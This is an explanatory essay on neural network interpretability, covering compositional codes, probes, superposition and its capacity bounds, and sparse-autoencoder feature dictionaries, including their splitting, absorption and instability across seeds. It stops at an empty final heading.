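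The number of regions a code distinguishes doesn't show whether it has this advantage. A dense code distinguishes just as many regions per neuron, but a network using one learns nothing about red stars from a red square. Only composition lets the network reuse what it learns about "red", and the same reuse lets a person explain "red" once. Olah therefore objects to descriptions of distributed representations that attribute both generalisation to new combinations and having more features than neurons to a single property. The commentary *Local versus distributed* (2005) had already called "local" and "distributed" a poor taxonomy of neural codes.

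### Why a successful probe proves little

Researchers often test whether a layer has a feature for "red" by training a probe, a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. However, a probe can tell red objects from others even when the layer has no such feature. Olah points out that it would succeed on the local code. It would put a positive weight on each of the four neurons for red objects, combining four unrelated neurons into a "red" feature that the layer itself doesn't have.

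Testing the probe on combinations left out of training shows which code the layer uses. For example, the probe could be trained on circles, squares and triangles in all four colours, then tested on stars. In the local code, the neurons for stars are always off during training, so if the probe's weights on them start at zero, they stay at zero. The probe then gives the same output for all four stars and can't pick out the red one. In the compositional code, the probe learns to rely on the neuron for red, which is also on for the red star, so it can pick out that star.

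The training set contains no stars of any colour because, if it included green, blue and black stars, the probe might learn that stars are never red. A failure on the red star could then be due to the skewed training set rather than the layer's code.

A probe on the mixed code would also pass the test, since each colour has the same pattern whatever the shape. The test can therefore detect composition but doesn't rule out superposition. Passing it also doesn't prove that the network uses the feature, which only an intervention can establish.

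### Held-out combinations in brains and models

Neuroscientists have a standard version of this test, called cross-condition generalization performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains it with red and blue circles and triangles. If the four activation patterns lie at the corners of a square, with colour varying in one direction and shape in the other, a decoder trained only on red objects to tell circles from triangles also works on blue ones.

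Brains show this arrangement in some tasks. An abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), with Marcus Benna as corresponding author, reported it in a simulated network and in the prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys doing a task whose rules repeatedly reversed. The abstract explains that the result isn't trivial because the square keeps several abstract variables. Neurons could represent one such variable by discarding everything else about the examples, but then they couldn't represent any others.

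The arrangement can also emerge with training. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, colours indicated which context the animal was in, with blue or green used in one set of stimuli and pink or khaki in another. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other. By the end, a decoder trained to distinguish the contexts in one set also worked on the other.

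A score below chance can also be informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell left from right using brain activity about a person's own position on a screen. When applied to the position of prey, it scored 0.73 for prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for prey the person had not chosen, where guessing would give 0.5. The low score means the brain activity distinguished left from right along a similar direction, but with the sign reversed. A list of features would then need two entries for "left", or one entry with a rule for when to flip its sign.

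Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the test to Llama and Qwen models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. The model sees one of four made-up words, answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. Each word has one correct answer in the first hidden context and the opposite answer in the second. The context switches without warning. A model that infers the switch from one mistake can reverse its answers for the other words without relearning each one.

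To see how the models represented the context, Zeng and Wang trained a decoder on two of the words and tested it on the other two. It scored 0.850 in sessions where the model inferred the switch and 0.754 in sessions where it didn't. Ordinary decoding, with all the words in training, scored nearly the same, at 0.862 and 0.788. The two kinds of decoding differed more in a separate comparison, where Zeng and Wang fine-tuned models on sequences from the task and grouped the activations by context, response and outcome. Fine-tuning raised the ordinary score for context from 0.750 to 0.869, but the score on held-out conditions only from 0.591 to 0.666. A researcher who looked only at the ordinary score would overestimate how separate the context is from everything else.

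They also changed the geometry directly by training models to keep the directions for context, response and outcome the same across conditions, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent, which suggests that this geometry helps the model generalise. But the training groups activations by the true context, so it may also teach the model something about the task.

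Uselis and colleagues also used a held-out test to find the link in vision models between additive activations and accuracy on unseen combinations. They trained probes on only 10 per cent of all combinations, and the probes did worst on a model with random weights. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) derives that if activations were exactly a sum of one vector per attribute value, two combinations per attribute value would be enough for perfect generalisation. Under the assumption of this structure, the pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2 exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on some attributes, such as colour and orientation, but did less well on others.

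### Separate subspaces or one product space

To use the held-out test, a researcher must already suspect that "red" is a feature. Another approach is to build training data from known parts and check whether the network represents them separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers in *Transformers learn factored representations*.

Their data come from five hidden processes running side by side. The simplest are machines with three hidden states, which move between states at random and emit a symbol at each step. An observer can't see which state a machine is in, but can keep a probability for each state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, two numbers are enough for each machine. The other processes are more general but also take two numbers each.

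An observer who tracks the five processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. An observer who tracks them jointly needs a value for every combination of states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ numbers. In general, for $N$ processes with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ states, the two options take

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - 1) \quad \text{or} \quad \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} d_i\right) - 1$$

dimensions. The sum grows linearly with the number of processes, and the product grows exponentially. Tracking the processes separately loses nothing as long as each new observation tells the observer about each process independently.

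At each step, the symbols from the five processes are combined into a single token. The 432 possible combinations are numbered arbitrarily, so a token's number doesn't show that there are five processes. The input is thus a local code, like Thorpe's sixteen neurons for sixteen objects. The transformer is trained only to predict the next token.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations, close to the 10 expected if the network tracks the five processes separately and far below the 135 expected if it tracks them jointly. A linear map could recover the probabilities for each process from the activations. The five subspaces were also nearly perpendicular. When the processes were varied one at a time, the dimensions that each used added up to 14, while all of them together spanned 12. The network already separates the processes when it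 turns a token into a vector. The table of token vectors has only about 12 significant dimensions, the number needed to encode each of the five sets of symbols separately.

The main model was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the full joint representation, which needs 242. Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a width of 480 and found qualitatively similar results, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

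To make separate tracking inaccurate, they then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell whether a token is genuine must allow that it could be informative about all five processes or about none, so the probabilities for the processes are no longer independent. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions at first. With 20 per cent of tokens replaced, they stayed close to ten throughout training, and with more noise they gradually used more. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate parts. Separate tracking might also just be the quickest way to improve prediction early in training, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

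The result was less clear in other architectures. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, matched the transformers, but the variation in larger ones spread over more dimensions.

These experiments support the premise that a network can discover parts and represent them in a number of dimensions that grows linearly with the number of parts. They don't yet show how to list the features of a network whose parts are unknown. Shai and colleagues located the subspaces using their knowledge of the processes, which they had designed, and they say that finding such subspaces without that knowledge will take new tools. The networks were also small and the data synthetic. Each part is represented by a two-dimensional region in which different positions stand for different probabilities, so an explanation has to describe that region rather than a single direction, which is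 enough for a feature like "red".

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to processes that influence each other. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents, each reacting to the other's last action. The networks again represented the agents in separate subspaces. To test whether the networks used these subspaces, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that tracked one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The predictions shifted about 98 per cent of the way to what the replacement implied. The same method didn't work well on every process they tried.

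They also prove that any joint process of this kind can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. So a description in parts always exists, and finding one is informative only if it is also shorter. The saving also depends on how much the network's input records about the processes. Merging several actions into one symbol can break the separation and force the network to use more dimensions. In the experiment with five processes, every token recorded all five symbols exactly. Ordinary text records far less about what produced it, so the clean separation in these toy cases may not carry over to language models.

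## Storing more features than neurons

The mixed code for coloured shapes fitted eight features into six neurons. A layer with real-valued activations can store many more features than it has neurons, because it can give each feature a direction and let the directions overlap. Its neurons then no longer match features one to one. In a linear representation, though, the activation vector is still a sum with one term for each active feature, so a list of features would still explain it. Storing features this way, called superposition, makes the list harder to find, and the number of neurons no longer limits its length.

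### Five features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and five features. The feature directions $w_1, \dots, w_5$ have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If the first neuron's axis runs along $w_1$, feature 1 raises that neuron's activation by 1, features 2 and 5 raise it by 0.31, and features 3 and 4 lower it by 0.81. Someone who studied only this neuron would see it respond to all five features.

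The simplest way to read a feature is to project the activation vector onto the feature's direction. If the features have values $x_1, \dots, x_5$, the reading for feature $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot (x_1 w_1 + \dots + x_5 w_5) = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Directions 72 degrees apart have a dot product of 0.31, and directions 144 degrees apart have one of −0.81, which gives these readings:

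| Features active at value 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the case in the middle row and calls its interference modest. Both active features have a reading of 1.31 instead of 1, but the inactive ones all have readings below zero, so nobody would mistake them for active. The interference is much worse in the bottom row, where feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is off. Features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activations as feature 2 alone at value 0.62, so even a cleverer method of reading couldn't distinguish the two cases. The plane can hold five features only if such pairs are rarely active together.

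Features whose directions overlap can still be read without interference. Suppose two features in a plane have directions 60 degrees apart, at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Projecting onto the first direction picks up all of the first feature and half of the second, while projecting onto (1, −0.58) picks up all of the first and none of the second. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction that reads it. Interference is small when a feature's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions that represent the other features. In a plane, an exactly perpendicular reading direction always exists for two features that lie along different lines, but not for three, because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both of the others.

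Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, don't prove that a layer is in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored on two neurons, with the feature directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Random initialisation can also put several features on one neuron, even in a layer with room for all of them. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover every feature to within a stated error.

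Superposition also rules out an obvious method of finding features one by one. In a layer without superposition, a researcher could find one feature's direction, remove everything along it, and search what remains for the next feature. In the pentagon, removing feature 1's direction leaves a single dimension, so the other four features all lie on the same line. Elhage and colleagues point out that a researcher can't simply remove a direction, even after establishing that it belongs to a feature.

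### When a small network starts to share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training produces such arrangements. They built a toy model whose features they chose themselves, so that they could check how the network stored each one. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions by computing $h = Wx$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and then tries to recover it:

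$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, which sets how much an error on that feature costs.

In one set of runs, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active, but it began to store extra features in shared dimensions as the features became sparser. Sharing started with the less important features and gradually spread to the most important.

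A smaller run by Elhage and colleagues, with five features and two dimensions, is easier to picture. When the features weren't sparse, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case by hand, which shows why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. Two on/off features share one dimension, and the layer stores $h = x_1 - x_2$. The decoder estimates feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is correct unless both features are on, in which case $h = 0$ and the decoder outputs 0 for both. If each feature is independently on with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and always treating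 the other as off gives an error of $p$. For features that are on 1 per cent of the time, sharing the dimension cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

This gain requires the ReLU, because without it even the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer represents, whereas with the local code a probe succeeded on a feature that the layer didn't have.

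Elhage and colleagues give a more general version of the same reasoning. They split the loss by the number of features active at once:

$$L = (1-S)^n L_n + \dots + (1-S)\,S^{n-1} L_1 + S^n L_0$$

As $S$ approaches 1, nearly all of the loss that depends on how the directions are arranged comes from inputs with one active feature. On those inputs, the ReLU turns every negative reading into zero, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss. Opposite pairs produce only negative interference, which explains why the network uses them so much.

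Positive interference is harder to remove. In the pentagon, a single active feature gives each of its neighbours a reading of 0.31. The network can cancel this with a negative bias and lengthen the feature directions to compensate. If the directions are 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, a single feature at value 1 reads as 1 and all the others read as 0. But a feature at value 0.5 then reads as only 0.28. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training had negative biases and lengthened directions of this kind.

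They also ran networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To see how much room each feature got, they defined its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's direction and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. This comes to 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for a feature in an opposite pair, and 2/5 for a feature in a pentagon. The total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions, so each extra feature has to take its share from the others. Over a wide range of sparsity the average stayed at 1/2, which means about 60 features in 30 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions simply doubled the number of features stored.

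Researchers at several other organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI, replicated the basic results. The experiments show that training can produce superposition when the data consist of sparse features. Elhage and colleagues built that sparsity in, so whether real data are also sparse has to be established separately. They expect sparsity in language models because these models contain information about people who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They also expect superposition to occur in real networks, but are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will.

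Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, also provide some evidence. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the vector for "tie" was a sum of several more basic vectors. The largest of these were close to words about clothing and words about competition records.

### A million features, a hundred at a time

Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise superposition as an ordering of four quantities, each far larger than the one before:

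$$\text{active features} \ll \text{neurons} \ll \text{features} \ll \text{patterns of active features}$$

Suppose a layer has a million features and exactly 100 are active on every input. The number of possible patterns is

$$\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100} \approx \frac{10^{600}}{100!} \approx 10^{442}$$

The list of features has a million entries. Adding another million would double its length but multiply the number of patterns by about $10^{30}$. This count treats features as either on or off. If each can have many strengths, there are far more patterns, but the list stays the same length because a feature's strength only scales its direction.

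If a million features combined freely, they would have about $10^{301{,}030}$ patterns. Sparsity reduces that number to $10^{442}$, which is still far too many to explain one by one, so Olah's reason for wanting a list of features applies to sparse layers too.

The example doesn't specify how many neurons the layer needs. Just giving each pattern its own on/off code would take 1,469 neurons, but such a code could be as arbitrary as Thorpe's dense code, and the next layer has to be able to read individual features from it. The number of neurons needed for that depends on how much interference builds up.

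### Why interference adds up

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that the dot product between any two feature directions is either 1/7 or −1/7. Each feature is either on or off, and counts as on if its reading passes a threshold.

An active feature adds 1 to its own reading and raises or lowers every other feature's reading by 1/7. With three features active, an inactive feature can read at most 3/7 and an active one at least 5/7, so a threshold of 4/7 separates active from inactive features for every set of three. With four active, these small overlaps can add up to raise an inactive feature's reading to 4/7 or lower an active one's to 4/7, so no threshold always works.

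These failures happen only when the overlaps all push a reading the wrong way. Most sets of features produce both positive and negative interference, which partly cancels out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six features in the same arrangement that the threshold method reads correctly. Suppose 100 active features each overlap by 0.01 with the direction of one other feature. The interference is 1, as large as a genuine signal, if all the overlaps have the same sign, but it is typically around 0.1 if the signs are random.

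A wide layer can read many more active features when they are a random selection than when it must read every possible set. When $n$ features far outnumber $m$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$ (the Welch bound). Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a suitable layer can therefore read every set of active features only up to a size of order $\sqrt{m}$. If the active features are a random selection, it can almost always read sets of up to order $m / \log n$. Ignoring constants, a layer with 10,000 dimensions and a million features could read every set of up to about 100 active features, and almost all random sets of up to about 700.

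### How wide the layer has to be

The smallest widths come from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. The measurements here are the activations $h = Wx$. Many different lists of feature values could have produced the same activations, and the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest total:

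$$\min_z \lVert z \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wz = h$$

Levine reports a theorem that this search exactly recovers every list with up to $k$ nonzero entries if the layer nearly preserves the length of every list with up to $2k$ nonzero entries. Random feature directions have this property, with high probability, once the width is some constant times $k \log(n/k)$. For 100 active features out of a million, $k \log(n/k)$ is about 921.

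The search can do better than separate projections because it fits all the features together. When features 1 and 2 of the pentagon were active, both read 1.31, because each projection included part of the other feature. A search restricted to values of zero or more would find that setting both features to 1 reproduces the activations exactly, so the interference would cause no error.

A neuron in the next layer can't carry out such a search, since it only applies a simple function to one weighted sum. Garg and colleagues therefore split the usual hypothesis that networks represent features linearly into two parts. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a single weighted sum is enough to read each feature, which linear representation doesn't guarantee.

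They then ask how wide a layer has to be if fixed linear readouts must recover every feature to within an error of $\varepsilon$. The readouts have to work on every input with at most $k$ active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The required width is at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log\frac{n}{k}$$

and a width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough. If the number of active features doubles, the width needed for linear reading therefore roughly quadruples, while the width needed for sparse search only about doubles.

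A width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, because random directions then overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$. Even if all $k$ active features shift a reading in the same direction, their combined interference is less than $\varepsilon$.

It is harder to prove that no other design can do much better, because the directions used to read features may differ from those that represent them. Garg and colleagues show that if a layer is too narrow, some reading direction overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with the directions that represent at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps must have the same sign, so an input that activates only $k$ features with same-sign overlaps makes the reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. They extend the limit to on/off features and conclude that adding a bias and an activation function doesn't let a layer store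 many more features.

| Reading method | Must be right for | Width needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse search | Every set of $k$ features | $k \log(n/k)$ is enough |
| One weighted sum per feature | Every set of $k$ features | Nearly $k^2$, times a logarithm |
| Weighted sum, bias and ReLU | Almost all random sets of about $k$ on/off features | $k \log n$ is enough |

The bottom row restates Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result on random selections of features. It suggests that the quadratic growth comes largely from requiring the readout to work for every combination. Training reduces a network's average error, so the network doesn't have to meet that requirement. But real text doesn't activate features at random. A page about chemistry, for example, activates many related features together. Elhage and colleagues found that toy models often use perpendicular directions for features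 that occur together, which would reduce the interference between them.

The lower limit of Garg and colleagues doesn't cover the example with 100 active features out of a million. Their theorem requires an allowed error larger than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{n}$, which here is about 2.2, more than the largest value a feature can have. The threshold method gives a rougher estimate. As with the 50 features, any set of 100 active features is readable if all overlaps are smaller than 1/199. By the Welch bound, a million directions can overlap that little only in a space of at least about 38,000 dimensions. The four quantities in the ordering would then be roughly 100, 38,000, 1,000,000 and $10^{442}$. The layer could be much narrower if its features only had to be read correctly most of the time.

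### How long the list can get

The list can be far longer than the layer is wide if few features are active at once. Suppose any five on/off features may be active together. If all overlaps are smaller than 0.1, inactive features read less than 0.5 and active ones more than 0.6, so a threshold between these values always works. A standard estimate for random directions shows that a space of $m$ dimensions has room for at least $e^{m/400}$ directions that overlap this little:

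| Width of the layer | Directions that are sure to fit |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28,000 |
| 8,192 | 780 million |
| 16,384 | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |

Doubling the width squares the number of features. At 8,192 dimensions, explaining every feature would take about 6,500 years of full-time work at one minute per feature, even though the length of the list of explanations would still be linear in the number of features.

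If a fixed share of the features is active, their number can grow only in proportion to the width, as the earlier comparison of Olah's claim with that of Elhage and colleagues showed. In the toy model, where every feature is active with the same probability $p = 1 - S$, the limit is, for some constant $C$,

$$m \ge C\, n\, p \log(1/p)$$

If we set the constant to 1 for illustration, the layer can hold about 4 features per dimension when each feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, 22 at 1 per cent, and 1,086 at 0.01 per cent. At any given frequency, the number of features is proportional to the number of dimensions, which agrees with the runs in which doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

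Language probably falls between these two assumptions. If a fixed share of features were active, a model that learned ten times as many features would have ten times as many active in every sentence. This seems unlikely, because most of the extra features would concern rare things, such as obscure people, that hardly any sentence mentions. A strictly fixed number also seems too rigid. As an intermediate case, suppose the most common feature is active on every input, the second most common on half of them, the third on a third, and so on. An average input would then have about 14 active features out of a million, or about 21 out of a billion. If real features behave like this, the number active grows so slowly that a layer could still store far more features than it has neurons.

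These figures describe how many features a layer could store, and a trained network may store far fewer. Shi and colleagues review results showing that, for some families of tasks, computing new features takes more width than storing them. The capacity results also assume that the feature directions are already known. Levine points out that a trained network doesn't come with a list of these directions, so researchers must infer both the directions and the feature values from the activations alone.

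## Extracting the list of features from a trained network

Researchers have to estimate a trained network's features from its activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of a long list called the feature dictionary. Each entry has a direction in activation space. If the entries matched the trained network's features, the dictionary would be the list that Olah's argument requires.

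### Rebuilding activations from a few entries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version. An encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a value for each of the $F$ entries:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction that reads entry $i$, and $b_i$ is a bias. The ReLU leaves most entries inactive, with a value of zero. A decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active entries, each scaled by its value, together with a constant vector $c$:

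$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could halve every value and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

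In the example of five features in a plane, features 1 and 2 each had a reading of 1.31 when both were active at value 1, and the other three readings were negative. An encoder with a bias of −0.31 turns these readings into 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the decoder reproduces the activations exactly. But when feature 1 is active alone, the same encoder gives it a value of 0.69 instead of 1. Computing one weighted sum per entry is fast, but unlike a sparse search, it can't adjust for which other features are active.

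Newer versions control sparsity differently. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

Many different sums of features can give the same activation vector, as in compressed sensing. The penalty favours sums with little feature activity, on the assumption that these are made up of the network's own features.

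This design turns Olah's argument into a training objective. An entry contributes the same direction whatever else is active, so a person who could explain the $F$ entries could explain every combination of them. But the design assumes that activations have this form and doesn't test it. For example, a feature that needs a plane or a curve can only appear as several entries. The researcher also chooses $F$ before training, so the length of the list doesn't measure how many features the network has.

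### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

By early 2024, sparse autoencoders had produced readable features from small transformers, but nobody knew whether they would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Working entries |
|---|---|---|
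| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead entry is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three dictionaries, on average fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Many entries had a clear meaning. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this entry at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The entries also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82 per cent of the entries the researchers sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

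To find concepts missing from the list, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase naming a concept and took the five most active entries. The model wrote an explanation of each entry, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 per cent of them. That dictionary also had more than 20 million dead entries, so a list can be incomplete even when the dictionary has unused space.

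Whether a concept had an entry in the dictionary depended largely on how often it appeared in text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of working entries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working entries. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. They expected finding the rest with their methods to take much more computing power than training the model.

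A feature dictionary can capture a concept without having a separate entry for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A dictionary whose entries combine to represent concepts should leave some concepts out, so a count of missing concepts can overstate what it lacks.

Later work has concentrated on open models and on testing the dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and SAEBench, which compares over 200 dictionaries on eight measures. They also review less encouraging results. In one comparison, classifiers built on dictionary entries did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Tools such as transcoders extend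 the method from activations to the computation between them.

### Features that split

Larger dictionaries add new concepts, but they also divide existing ones into several entries, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The network might have eleven San Francisco features that the smaller dictionaries had no room to separate, or the training objective might reward longer lists regardless of what the network contains.

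In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed that the objective can favour a list with too many entries. The data were points in 100 dimensions, scattered at random around two centres, so the correct list had two entries. But a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra entries can reproduce some of the random scatter, which two entries can't. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so more training examples wouldn't remove the advantage.

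The same team found that GPT-2 small, an early language model, appeared to spread a simple two-valued property (which of two names came first in a sentence) over at least ten entries. Most of the entries responded to separate small sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

Researchers can detect splitting when they already have a concept in mind. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests for it in Gemma Scope dictionaries, using the first letter of a word as the concept. The test selects the single entry that best identifies words starting with a given letter, then the best two, and so on. Each set is scored with F1, a measure that combines missed words and false alarms. In one example, adding a second entry raised the score sharply for L, which indicates that the feature for L had split, but barely changed the score for N.

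### General entries with exceptions

Splitting makes the list longer, but each entry may still have a clear meaning. Absorption is worse for Olah's argument because it makes the meaning of one entry depend on another. It can happen whenever a feature is active only when a more general feature is also active.

Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "bird" by perpendicular directions of length 1, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and every bird activates both. A dictionary that matches these features has two active entries for a bird, with a total penalty of $2\lambda$. Another dictionary gives its "bird" entry the direction $w_A + w_B$ and switches "animal" off for birds. It reproduces the activations equally well, but the penalty for a bird falls to $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$, while the penalty for other animals is unchanged. Minimizing the objective therefore favors the dictionary whose "animal"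 entry is active only for animals that are not birds. Shi and colleagues give a general form of this construction, with a penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions and so falls from 2 to 1.

Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate the "animal" entry most strongly would see cats, dogs and horses, and would have no reason to suspect an exception. An animal may also be present when the "animal" entry is off, so ruling one out requires checking "bird" and every other entry that might have absorbed part of the general feature.

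Shi and colleagues report that one entry in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B identifies words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but stays off for the word "short", which has its own entry. Setting the "short" entry to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next tokens. No other entry changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the "short" direction that pointed towards "starts with S", so that part carried the first-letter information. This establishes absorption for one entry, and *A is for Absorption* finds higher rates of it in the larger and sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries.

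### Lists that change with the random seed

Training starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds in dictionaries with 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B. They saw the same kind of disagreement in three language models. If a layer had one correct list and the method reliably found it, changing the seed would only change the order of the entries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

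Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which entries change. They trained 96 dictionaries with 16,384 entries each on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed. An entry counted as reappearing in another dictionary if some direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Few entries were close to that average. Many came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. (The figure isn't comparable with the 30 per cent above, because the model, the size of the dictionaries and the matching rule all differ.)

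The unstable entries mattered less. They were active on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one. Removing the stable entries still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

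Unstable entries weren't pure noise either. Taken together, their directions filled much the same region of activation space in every run. This is possible because one region can have many sets of axes. In four dimensions, for example, a dictionary might use the four coordinate axes, while another uses

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

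Both sets span the whole space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so comparing their entries would yield no matches.

These results suggest that part of the list is reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But an entry that reappears across runs isn't necessarily a feature of the network, because the same training objective could produce the same mistake, such as absorption, in every run.

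### What the dictionary leaves out

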